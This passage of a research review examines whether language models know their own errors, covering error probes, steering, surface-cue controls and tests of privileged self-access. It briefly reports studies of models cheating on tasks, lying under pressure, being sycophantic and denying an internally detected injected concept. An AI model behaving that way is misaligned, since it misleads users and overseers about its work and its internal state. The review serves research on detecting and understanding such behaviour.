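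Extended reasoning left the probe's score unchanged but lowered Qwen3 4B's accuracy on the altered problems from 27.9% to 1.2%. The model wrote only about 90 tokens on average, so its reasoning may have been cut short.

A planted error tests whether a model's activity responds to a mistake in a text it reads. Suppose the model can work out that three boxes of 12 make 36. If the text gives 37, the model's result conflicts with the text, and a probe could detect the conflict. If the model had calculated 37 itself, there might be no conflict to find, because repeating the same faulty calculation would give 37 again. Detecting natural errors requires some other sign, such as a weak or divided signal behind the answer. Sun and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about a model's own errors, even though they report lower accuracy. Goel and colleagues' probe also gives only one score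 per trace, so it doesn't locate the error.

### Who knows, the model or the probe?

Sun and colleagues trained a probe to predict the correct digit, and it was right more than 90% of the time, even though Gemma got half of the sums wrong. Gemma may have computed the right digit and then failed to output it. Or the probe may have learned to add the two numbers itself, using the hidden state to identify them.

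To check whether the probe was doing the addition itself, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5 to read the digits of the two numbers, with 88% to 100% accuracy. The correct result became readable only in much later layers. If the probe were adding the numbers, it should have been able to do so at layer 5. Sun and colleagues conclude that the later layers hold partial and noisy information about the result, which the probe cleans up. The check makes it unlikely that the probe does all of the addition, but later layers might also hold the two numbers in a form that is easier to add.

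Even when the hidden state contains the right answer, the model's output probabilities may reveal it too. In claim 5, anyone who saw the probabilities would know that Prague was almost as probable as Vienna. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared a decoder that read the final hidden state with one that read only the model's scores for the possible answers. On errors that models made late in training, reading the hidden state had no detectable advantage.

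A hidden state usually preserves most of the text, so a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn almost any task from it. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to tell nouns, verbs and other parts of speech apart. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and retrained the probes to predict these labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising them.

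selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real labels, but the neural network could have done so largely by memorising words. This is the main argument for simple probes. A control for an error probe could randomly label each entity right or wrong and use that label for every mention of it, so that all mentions of Vienna, for example, share one label. If the probe learned these labels nearly as well as the real ones, it might just have memorised which names tend to be wrong.

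Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the baseline for probes, but it depends on the model as well as the probe. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the trained model with a random one, accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially, so the hidden states affect how easily a probe can memorise.

By the same reasoning, a better score from a stronger probe needs care. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, got an AUROC of 0.953 from a neural network and 0.902 from a linear probe on long answers by Qwen2.5 7B. The neural network may read a more complicated signal in the activity, or it may have learned more from the labels. (Their results list the same figures for accuracy as for AUROC, which is unlikely to be right, so the exact numbers are doubtful.)

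Goel and colleagues trained their probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth, which checks whether it had only memorised the kinds it was trained on. The AUROC was at least 0.916 for every model and held-out kind of error, and 1.00 for wrong units and results ten times too large. The probe therefore wasn't limited to the kinds of error it had seen, though it could still have been responding to numbers and words that looked out of place.

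None of these tests shows whether the model uses the signal. To find out, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. In steering, they add a fixed vector to the hidden state to push it towards "correct". The vector usually comes from the probe's weights or from the average difference between hidden states in right and wrong cases.

Steering has mostly failed to correct errors. Roy and colleagues steered each of their seven models at six strengths and corrected no wrong answers. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues trained a very small model, with 3 million parameters, on a game of combining six numbers to reach a target. By the end of the model's reasoning, a probe could predict whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. But when they steered individual attention heads on 256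 problems, the best settings corrected five answers and spoiled three or four. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), steering along the direction of an error probe had no more effect than steering in a random direction.

These failures are weaker evidence against knowledge of errors than they may seem. Someone can realise that Vienna is wrong without being able to think of Prague, and pushing a hidden state towards "correct" doesn't supply the missing fact. Most of the experiments also measured whether the answer improved, not whether the model became more or less likely to call it wrong, which is more relevant. Kumaran and colleagues came closer to testing this when they altered Gemma's activity after it had answered and changed its verdict on the answer.

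Removing a signal sometimes has a clearer effect than adding one. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors on medical questions, steering didn't correct the errors, but erasing the probe's direction lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing the direction of a probe for true and false statements changed a model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing 16 components related to that direction changed it on 12.1%, compared with 0.7% for random components. Models seem to use some of the information these probes detect, but this has to be tested separately for each probe.

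Goel and colleagues also used their probe to trigger repairs. Replacing the suspect step with a newly generated one cut the share of traces that set off the probe from nearly all to between 32% and 39%. On 65 traces with Qwen2.5 3B, this corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 correct ones wrong. In another method, the model generated several versions of the next step, and the researchers kept the one the probe scored as least like an error. This corrected four answers and made one wrong. The planted error was evidently not the main cause of most of the wrong answers.

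### How probe scores can be inflated

Training a probe at every layer and reporting the best result on the test data can inflate the score. If 20 useless probes have independent scores on a test of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the best will have an AUROC of about 0.61 on average. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because neighbouring layers give similar results. It also matters less when the signal is strong and spread over many layers. In *Confidently Wrong*, fixing the layer in advance at two thirds of the model's depth lowered the score by at most 0.013 compared with the best layer. Roy and colleagues reported each probe's best result from five token positions, and token confidence still beat most of the probes.

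The remedy is to choose the layer on separate data, as Nwadike and colleagues did, or to set it in advance, as Obeso and colleagues did by default.

If near-duplicates appear in both the training and the test data, a probe may recognise a question instead of detecting an error. Goel and colleagues generated many similar problems from templates, so they repeated their test with all versions of a problem on the same side of the split. AUROC changed by no more than 0.003. This split doesn't remove every similarity, because different problems can still come from the same template.

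Obeso and colleagues' trivia scores may have benefited from overlap between training and test questions. They trained the main probes on answers from several models and kept each model's training and test trivia questions separate, but a question in one model's training data could also be in another's test data. A probe for Llama 3.3 70B might therefore have been trained on Llama 3.1 8B's answer to a question in its own test. Overlap is unlikely to explain the long-answer results, because scores on long answers were equally high for medical questions, which were never used in training.

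Adapters, which are trainable weights inside the model, can add knowledge to the detector. They can learn from thousands of labelled answers which kinds of statement tend to be false, whereas the linear probe for Llama 3.3 70B has only about 8,000 weights and leaves the model unchanged. Adapters trained without a penalty for changing the model's output lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding the penalty prevented this drop and left the AUROC at 0.89, but a detector can still learn new facts without changing the model's output.

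On long answers by the two Llama models, adapters raised the linear probe's AUROC by at most about 0.04, so most of the score didn't depend on them. They are a bigger concern for the transfer test, in which every detector had adapters. All five detectors learned from the same annotator's labels on answers to the same pool of questions, which may partly explain why they did so well on each other's text. Repeating the test with linear probes would show how much of the transfer occurs without adapters.

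## Surface cues and difficulty as rival explanations

All the measures so far face the same rival explanation. Models make more errors on rare names, long numbers and hard questions, so a score could predict errors from these difficulty cues alone, without information about whether the model got a particular answer wrong.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about famous people and gets 20 wrong, then answers 100 about obscure people and gets 70 wrong. A detector that flags every question about an obscure person catches 70 of the 90 errors and wrongly flags 30 of the 110 right answers. Its AUROC is 0.75, even though it uses no information about the answers. Within either group, its AUROC falls to 0.5. If surface cues and difficulty fully explain how well error scores work, any error score's AUROC should also fall to 0.5 once researchers hold both fixed.

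### Cues at four levels

| Level | Examples of cues |
|---|---|
| Question | Topic, fame of the subject, number of steps, form of the question |
| Wording of the answer | Unusual words or numbers, style, overlap with another text |
| Position | Early or late step, start of a sentence or word |
| Length | Long answers, or answers that vary in length when the model tries again |

Different models can use many of the same cues in a question. Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and about 75% of mathematics questions.

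*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several such cues. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3 8B got nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others, so a detector could predict its errors well just by recognising the domain. Questions with two options are easier to get right by luck than open ones. Faulty marking can also create a cue. If a dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a detector can learn that answers to this kind of question are usually marked wrong.

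Wording and position can both indicate where an error is. As earlier sections described, the tokens alone were enough to find most of the errors that Goel and colleagues planted, and always naming the first or last step can find many errors.

Length is the easiest cue to measure. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared it with several detectors on three sets of questions. For Mistral 7B, the average length of several answers to a question had an AUROC of 0.713, against 0.635 for a token confidence score and 0.732 for semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, length did somewhat worse than both. Santilli and colleagues had found length competitive only when the marking relied on word overlap, but *The Illusion of Progress* used a language model to mark the answers. That marker counted refusals as errors, so part of the length effect may come from refusals with long explanations.

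### Detectors that read the wording

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, using 12 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all the methods on Llama 3.3 70B and ran four of them on the other models, using two datasets.

In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a right and a wrong answer, prepared in advance. As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words, which requires no language model. The table compares this control with two supervised probes on Llama 3.3 70B. SAPLMA, from 2023, reads the last token at one layer, while DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, reads how the hidden state changes between four of the upper layers.

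| Dataset | Both answers in the prompt? | Word overlap | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal cases | yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench (several subjects) | no | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth (answers from documents) | no | not applicable | 0.46 | 0.47 |

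DRIFT's score of 0.96 on HaluEval is less impressive than it looks, because word overlap scores 0.98. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu repeated the test with freely generated answers, DRIFT fell to 0.62. Having the answers in the prompt does not help every method, since SAPLMA and most of the others scored close to chance on HaluEval.

On HaluBench, where the prompt contains no prepared answers, both probes still performed well, averaging about 0.88 over the 12 models. Checking for contradictions among ten further responses averaged only 0.56. The strength of the overlap cue on HaluBench is unclear, because the study's results table lists 0.77 and one of its diagrams shows about 0.50. Even 0.77 wouldn't directly explain the probes' success, because the overlap control uses the reference answer, which the probes couldn't see. But a DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench scored only 0.48 to 0.60 on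 the other five datasets, so it probably learned something specific to HaluBench.

On RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and that none did significantly better than chance. However, their results table includes two scores outside that range, 0.39 and 0.78. The 0.78 came from a method that measures how much the hidden states vary across ten responses. In Agnimo and colleagues' test on RAGTruth, counting tokens scored 0.75 on one model's responses, so scores above 0.57 are possible on this dataset.

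The study may also provide little evidence about whether models detect their own errors. HaluBench comes with a single set of 250 right and 250 wrong answers, and RAGTruth comes with existing human annotations, so the models under test were probably reading text that other models had written.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

A detector can do without the answer altogether. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took the hidden state of six open models at the last token of a question, before the model had written anything. They then computed

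direction = average hidden state before right answers − average hidden state before wrong answers

and scored each new question by how far its hidden state lay along this direction. For comparison, they trained a text-only predictor on embeddings of the questions. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a text, and these came from a separate OpenAI model, so the predictor had no access to the hidden states of the model it was predicting. Both methods learned from trivia questions only. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models.

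| Test questions | Text-only predictor | Probe on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On trivia, the text-only predictor did better than the probe for five of the six models. It lost most of its advantage on other subjects, while the probe kept working on everything except the school mathematics problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's competence that the question's text lacks.

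The transfer rules out cues that exist only in the trivia set, but not general ones, such as how famous a person is or how large the numbers in a sum are. The hidden state may simply represent these general cues better than the embedding does. The examples fit this reading. Among Mistral 7B's correct birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein got the highest scores. A. A. Milne, also famous, got a very high score too, even though the model gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

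Whatever such a probe reads, it can't locate a mistake, because it gives a single score before the answer exists.

Seo and colleagues used question-only prediction to estimate how much of a probe's score comes from the question. They trained a classifier on the output of a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to know many of the answers, and subtracted its AUROC:

gain = AUROC of the probe − AUROC of the question-only classifier

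On ParaRel, the dataset with large differences between domains, a probe on Llama 3 8B reached an AUROC of 0.888 and the question-only classifier reached 0.826, a gain of 0.062 for the probe. Seo and colleagues then split the data so that the test domains never appeared in training. The probe fell to 0.703, but the classifier fell further, to 0.576, so the gain rose to 0.128. The second test is therefore better evidence that the probe detects something about the model, even though both scores were lower. Some of this gain may still come from cues in the question, because the classifier's encoder is small and will miss some cues that a knowledgeable reader would notice.

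### What each control removes

Researchers can control for cues in two ways. They can use a baseline to show how much of the detector's score a cue could explain, or they can change which cases they compare so that the cue can't help the detector.

| Control | What it accounts for | What can still predict errors |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Wording and length, as far as the baseline can read them | Cues that only a more knowledgeable reader notices |
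| Question-only baseline | Topic, fame, difficulty | Wording and length of the answer |
| Groups of similar length or difficulty | The cue used for grouping | All other cues |
| Training on one dataset, testing on another | Habits of a single dataset | Cues common to both |
| Several answers to the same question | Everything about the question | Wording and length of the answers |
| Matched pairs that differ in one place | The question and most of the wording | The changed words themselves |
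| Comparison inside one response | The question and the total length | Position, and differences in difficulty between claims |

Kumaran and colleagues checked Gemma's verdicts with a text-only baseline that used the words and lengths of the questions and answers. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing every new detector with naive classifiers and simple linear probes, and testing it on a dataset not used to train or tune it.

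Some detectors still beat a judge when researchers group cases by difficulty or length. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) sorted competition mathematics problems into the dataset's five difficulty levels for each of three models. A probe beat the judge, a yes-or-no check, in all 15 groups, by 0.021 to 0.188 AUROC. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detector beat an outside judge in each of four length groups, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 against 0.89 to 0.97. These results make it unlikely that difficulty or length alone explains the detectors' advantage. However, problems at the same level can still differ a lot in difficulty, and the levels don't measure how hard each problem is for a particular model.

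Comparing several answers to the same question is stricter. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) has a model attempt each problem several times and then subtracts what the attempts have in common:

centred state = hidden state of one attempt − average hidden state over all attempts at that problem

Any part of the hidden state that is the same in every attempt at a problem, including a fixed signal of the problem's difficulty, cancels out. The AUROC then compares successful attempts only with failed attempts at the same problem. This kind of control made a large difference for the token confidence scores that Zhou and colleagues tested.

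A test of whether a detector can locate errors has to compare claims within one response. Some of those claims still look riskier than others, so a convincing test would also have a reader that sees only the text rank them by how likely they are to be wrong, and check whether the detector ranks them more accurately.

### A lead that disappears

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) applied several of these controls to one probe. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for each token. It had to decide whether a statement followed from a short list of facts and rules. The probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, in cases where the model hadn't yet stated an answer, and predicted whether the answer would be right.

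On a first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758 and token confidence had 0.515. But the model gets questions wrong more often when they need longer proofs, and proof and prompt length alone scored 0.686. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 new questions and fixed the main analysis in advance. The table compares the probe with other predictors of error on these questions. In the last two rows, each pair contains a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and the score is the share of pairs in which the right answer ranked higher.

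| Rival | Cases compared | Probe | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | All questions | 0.683 | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and six facts about the question | All questions | 0.683 | 0.681 |
| Token confidence and six facts about the question | Pairs for the same question | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Word-based classifier reading the same 48 tokens | Pairs for the same question | 0.74 | 0.75 |

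The probe's AUROC was 0.153 higher than that of token confidence alone, but only 0.002 higher when the baseline also included the six facts about the question, such as proof length and the number of rules. One of the six was the correct option, which a reader could know only by solving the question, so this control is somewhat stricter than a pure test of difficulty. Combining the probe with this baseline raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the test set had only 59 wrong answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

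The probe picked the right answer in 74% of pairs. Both answers in a pair belong to the same question, so the probe wasn't relying on difficulty alone. However, a simple classifier that used only the words did just as well. The probe also did much better when the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one (76% correct, compared with 52% in the other pairs). Kirin suggests that the model may reach wrong answers more quickly, which evidently shows in the text too.

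### What difficulty cues are good for

A reader who wants fewer errors may not care where a warning comes from. In the example with famous and obscure people, refusing every question about an obscure person would cut the errors from 90 to 20 and the error rate among the answers given from 45% to 20%, but it would also lose 30 right answers. Such a detector would teach something useful to someone who doesn't know which subjects are hard for a model.

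A simple cue can also predict errors almost as well as a larger set of variables. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that describe chest X-rays and found that response length alone predicted false content with an AUROC of 0.78. A fitted model using only length reached 0.843, and adding confidence, request type and one other variable raised this to 0.858.

People rely on cues too. Seo and colleagues cite the psychologist Asher Koriat's work on the feeling of knowing, in which people infer whether they know something from how much comes to mind, and how easily and vividly, instead of inspecting their memory directly. This weakens the objection that a model using cues can't have any self-knowledge. But Koriat's cues come from the person's own attempt to remember, which an onlooker can't observe, whereas anyone can tell how long a response is or how famous its subject is.

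Surface cues stop helping to predict mistakes when they no longer vary. On narrow questions about the X-rays, where all the responses were short, length had an AUROC of 0.449, no better than chance. Cues can also fail when the subject changes. The text-only predictor fell from 0.81 on trivia to 0.44 on arithmetic.

### When a cue makes errors look safe

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) planted a misleading cue to test how it affected detectors. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on texts describing half of them. They set a probability, ρ, that a person's surname determined an attribute. At ρ = 0, the surname revealed nothing about the attribute. At ρ = 0.9, it determined the birth city of about nine people in ten, and the rest got a random city.

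The researchers then asked the models for the birthplaces of people from the training texts and of new people who differed from them only in the middle name. The new people did not appear in the training texts, so any birthplace a model gave for them was made up. The researchers tested how well five kinds of detector could separate made-up answers from remembered ones: perplexity (a measure of token confidence over the whole answer), two versions of entropy, a score based on attention, and a linear probe. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and most failed at 0.9. The same happened when the researchers trained an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model on the invented facts.

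Their explanation is that a strong pattern makes a model confident about people it has never read about. They proved a version of this for a simplified problem in which every label is +1 or −1. Where a pattern exists, 99% of the labels follow it, so the average label there is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

or −0.98 where the pattern favours −1. A model that has memorised its training data and also generalises well will give new cases in this region a value close to the average. If confidence is the size of that value, it is about 0.98 for cases the model has never seen, and any threshold below that accepts them as known. Where there is no pattern, confidence in new cases falls towards zero and detection is easy. The proof covers kernel regression, a simpler kind of model, and idealised, very wide neural networks. It makes the explanation plausible for language models without establishing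 it.

The invented people test whether a model can tell that it has never read about someone, which isn't quite the same as detecting a false belief. Wang and colleagues therefore also used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured how strongly the model's answer was associated with the question:

association = Wikipedia articles that mention both / Wikipedia articles that mention either

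They sorted the questions into five groups by this number. As association rose, the detectors became steadily worse on gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and in the top group most were barely better than guessing. In tests that also included GPT-5, stronger association went with higher stated confidence and more agreement among ten answers. They didn't set the level of association themselves in these tests, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

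In one example, the model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" had an association of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. Claim 8 of the Einstein answer is probably the same kind of error.

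A model can also get a question wrong when it combines facts the model knows separately. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about scientists that each relied on two facts, both of which the model could give when asked for them separately. Six detectors based on hidden states or uncertainty had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.73 on these questions. A checker that could read the scientists' full profiles reached 0.93, so the errors were easy to find with that evidence.

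A model's consistent errors are harder to detect than its unstable ones. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tested a detector on LLaDA, a diffusion language model. The detector combined features of the question with signs of how the answer developed as the model filled it in. On trivia, its AUROC was 0.97 for unstable errors and 0.71 for errors the model repeated. A reader who asks the model again and gets the same wrong answer would probably trust that answer more.

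## Testing for access that an outside observer lacks

Any reader can use difficulty cues to predict a model's errors, so researchers can test whether the model has access to anything more by comparing its predictions with another reader's. If it has such privileged access, it should predict its errors better than an equally able observer who gets the same text. But neither a better score nor an equal one would settle whether the model has privileged access.

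### The observer argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The model has information about its errors that nobody could get from the text.
2. This information affects the signal that researchers measure, such as the model's flags or a probe's score.
3. The observer makes as good use of the text as the model does.

If all three premises hold, the model's signal should beat the observer's. If it doesn't, at least one of them is false, but not necessarily the first.

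A fair test of whether a model has information missing from the text has to show the observer all of the text, including the model's reasoning. If the model considers Prague in its reasoning and then writes Vienna in claim 5 of the Einstein answer, an observer who sees only the ten claims lacks a written clue. A copy of the model reading the same text would have the same hidden states, along with any private information they held. A tie between a model and its copy therefore doesn't show that other observers could do as well.

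A model may also have the information without using it in its replies, so a test can miss it depending on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected concepts into the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed an earlier part of a conversation. The model denied this when asked, although its hidden states showed clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in language models might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

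"Equally able" is the hardest condition to meet. Two models with the same accuracy can know different facts, and an observer that happens to know about Prague will catch claim 5 without any access to the author's processing. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) gives an example with natural errors from a task in which models clicked on targets. GPT-6.1 made 23 wrong clicks. A second attempt by GPT-6.1 disagreed with four of them, while an attempt by a different model disagreed with 14. The models repeated 64% to 83% of their own errors when they tried again. The other model flagged more clicks overall, but when both methods accepted the same share of clicks, it still caught nine errors while GPT-6.1 caught six. An observer can evidently catch more errors than the author because it makes different mistakes, whatever access the author has.

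A model may find its own mistakes better than another model does just because it is better at checking. The online essay *introspection in llms a proposal for how to think about it* describes two comparisons that researchers have used. The first tests whether a model predicts its own outputs better than it predicts other models' outputs. The second tests whether it predicts its own outputs better than other models predict them. A model could pass the first because its outputs are easy to predict, and the second because it is a good predictor. Having two models each judge both their own work and the other's separates these explanations from privileged access.

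Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection must also require second-order computation, in which the model represents its own processing. For example, a weak memory of where Einstein taught could lower the model's confidence directly, without the model representing the memory as weak. The strong reading of "knows" requires only privileged access, so a model could satisfy that reading without meeting this requirement.

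### Temperature and the stricter definition

Song and colleagues define introspection by comparing the model with third parties who use no more computation than it does. Without this limit, an outsider with the model's weights could eventually work out any internal state, so no access would be privileged. Taken literally, the definition would mean that no model could count as introspecting, because a third party could run a copy of the model using the same amount of computation. But the definition also requires that the third party have no special knowledge of the situation, which presumably rules out someone who knows exactly which model to copy and what input it has received.

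Song and colleagues tested whether four models could tell their own temperature (the setting that controls how randomly they choose tokens). They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models to write a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and each model then said whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often after writing about a fictional creature than after writing about an elephant.

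In a second experiment, Song and colleagues kept only the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above. They compared the temperature reports of the model that wrote each sentence with predictions made from the prompt and sentence alone, both by the same model in a fresh request and by other models. None of the three did better than guessing, so models had no advantage in reporting on their own sentences.

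This clearly shows how a report that seems introspective can come from reading the text, but it is weaker evidence about errors. The software normally applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model has no direct record of the setting and could only infer it from the tokens chosen. Errors come from the model's own computation, which could leave traces that temperature doesn't.

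### Probes on the model and on its peers

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach and colleagues looked for such traces without relying on what models report. They used three models of similar size: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions came from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K).

Suppose the aim is to predict Llama's errors. Llama answers every question, and a program marks the answers. One probe learns to predict those marks from Llama's hidden state at the last token of the question. Another learns to predict the same marks from Gemma's hidden state as Gemma reads the same question. Both probes see only the question, before any answer exists. The researchers repeated this for every pair of models at every fifth layer, and also tried an embedding model as an observer. The measure of privileged access is

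premium gap = AUROC of the probe on the model itself − AUROC of the best probe on another model

There was no reliable gap on the full sets of questions. Gemma had a small one on factual questions, but its activity was also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' errors, which suggests that Gemma represents questions better in general.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a real gap. An invented example, in which two models agree on 800 of 1,000 questions, shows how this could happen.

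| | Observer model right | Observer model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target model right | 500 | 100 |
| Target model wrong | 100 | 300 |

Suppose a probe on the observer model detects only whether the observer will get a question right. The probe measures nothing specific to the target model, yet it predicts the target's errors with an AUROC of 0.79 because the two models mostly fail on the same questions. On the 200 questions that only one of the models gets right, the same probe has an AUROC of zero, since the target is wrong exactly when the observer is right.

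The researchers therefore tested the probes on the disagreements alone, which left 1,588 to 2,320 questions for each pair of models on TriviaQA. They didn't retrain the probes on those questions. If they had, the observer's probe could have learned to reverse its prediction, and in the example its AUROC would rise from 0 to 1. The probe would then appear to predict the target model's correctness very well, while still detecting only the observer's own success.

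The table gives the premium gaps on factual questions, averaged over layers. These figures come from a version of the analysis that added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, to the observers.

| Target model | Questions | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | All | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Disagreements | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
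| Llama 3.1 8B | Disagreements | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Disagreements | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 |

In the main analysis, which left out the larger observer, all nine gaps on disagreements were statistically significant. When the larger observer was included, all nine gaps were still positive and seven were significant. On MATH, however, each model's own probe did slightly worse than the best observer's, by 0.004 to 0.011, even on disagreements. GSM1K showed no advantage for a model's own probe either, though its disagreement sets had only 142 to 216 questions.

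Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage on factual questions at about 5%. This seems to mean that the model's own probe closes about 5% of the gap between the best observer and a perfect score, rather than adding five points of AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the figures imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best observer and 0.53 for Gemma's own probe. The evidence for an advantage is fairly good, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.53 would be almost useless for finding errors on these questions.

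The advantage was absent in early layers, appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model, and grew from there. This fits the idea that the private information is whether the model retrieved a fact. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on the problem itself, which any model can read. In another test, the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns. Probes fell to chance on GSM1K but kept about three quarters of their above-chance performance on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, so much of the signal on those two datasets seems to be familiarity with the things mentioned.

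One objection is that disagreements occur on borderline questions, where a model's activity may be unusual in ways that favour its own probe. Ashuach and colleagues reply that harder questions should hurt all probes about equally, whereas the observers' probes lost more. But the observers' probes should be expected to lose more anyway, because they learned from the full set that the observer's success predicts the target's success, which is always wrong on disagreements. This is an unfair handicap, though retraining the probes would have given the observer an unfair advantage.

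This handicap makes the size of the gap hard to interpret, but it doesn't fully explain the gap. The observer has the handicap only if its activity reflects its own success, which would be information specific to one model. A probe on an embedding model wouldn't have the handicap on the same subset, because an embedding model answers no questions.

Marking mistakes are another concern. The program marked a factual answer right only if it contained an accepted name, so it marked a correct answer wrong if the model used an unlisted form of the name. If the other model used a listed form, the question counted as a disagreement. Some of the private information could therefore be about how a model phrases its answers.

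### Predicting behaviour

A model might lack a useful signal about a single question but still know its general strengths and weaknesses. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine evaluations of behaviour, including accuracy, sycophancy, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. They used six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), which they ran with and without extended reasoning.

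The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measured how often a model abandoned a right answer in each academic subject when a user objected. The model then predicted its rate for each subject. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual rates, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. The table gives averages over models and evaluations.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
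| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the same questions (averaged) | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behaviour (averaged) | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself rather than about AI agents in general did not. Averaging several models' answers smooths out their individual quirks, which may explain part of the lead of 0.35 over 0.24. Averaging can't explain the result for AI agents in general, because that prediction came from one model. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions with every model's behaviour, and found a correlation of 0.27 with the predicting model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that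 of the others.

A model's record of past behaviour helped the model no more than it helped an outsider. Models that saw their own results on other parts of an evaluation scored 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, which saw the same results and knew which model they came from, scored 0.28. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been better at analysing the results than some of the smaller models, but the models also did no better with their own records than with another model's.

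The accuracy evaluation is the closest to knowledge of errors, and it is also where the test reveals least. Models largely agree on which subjects are hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliably measurable variation is specific to one model as

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

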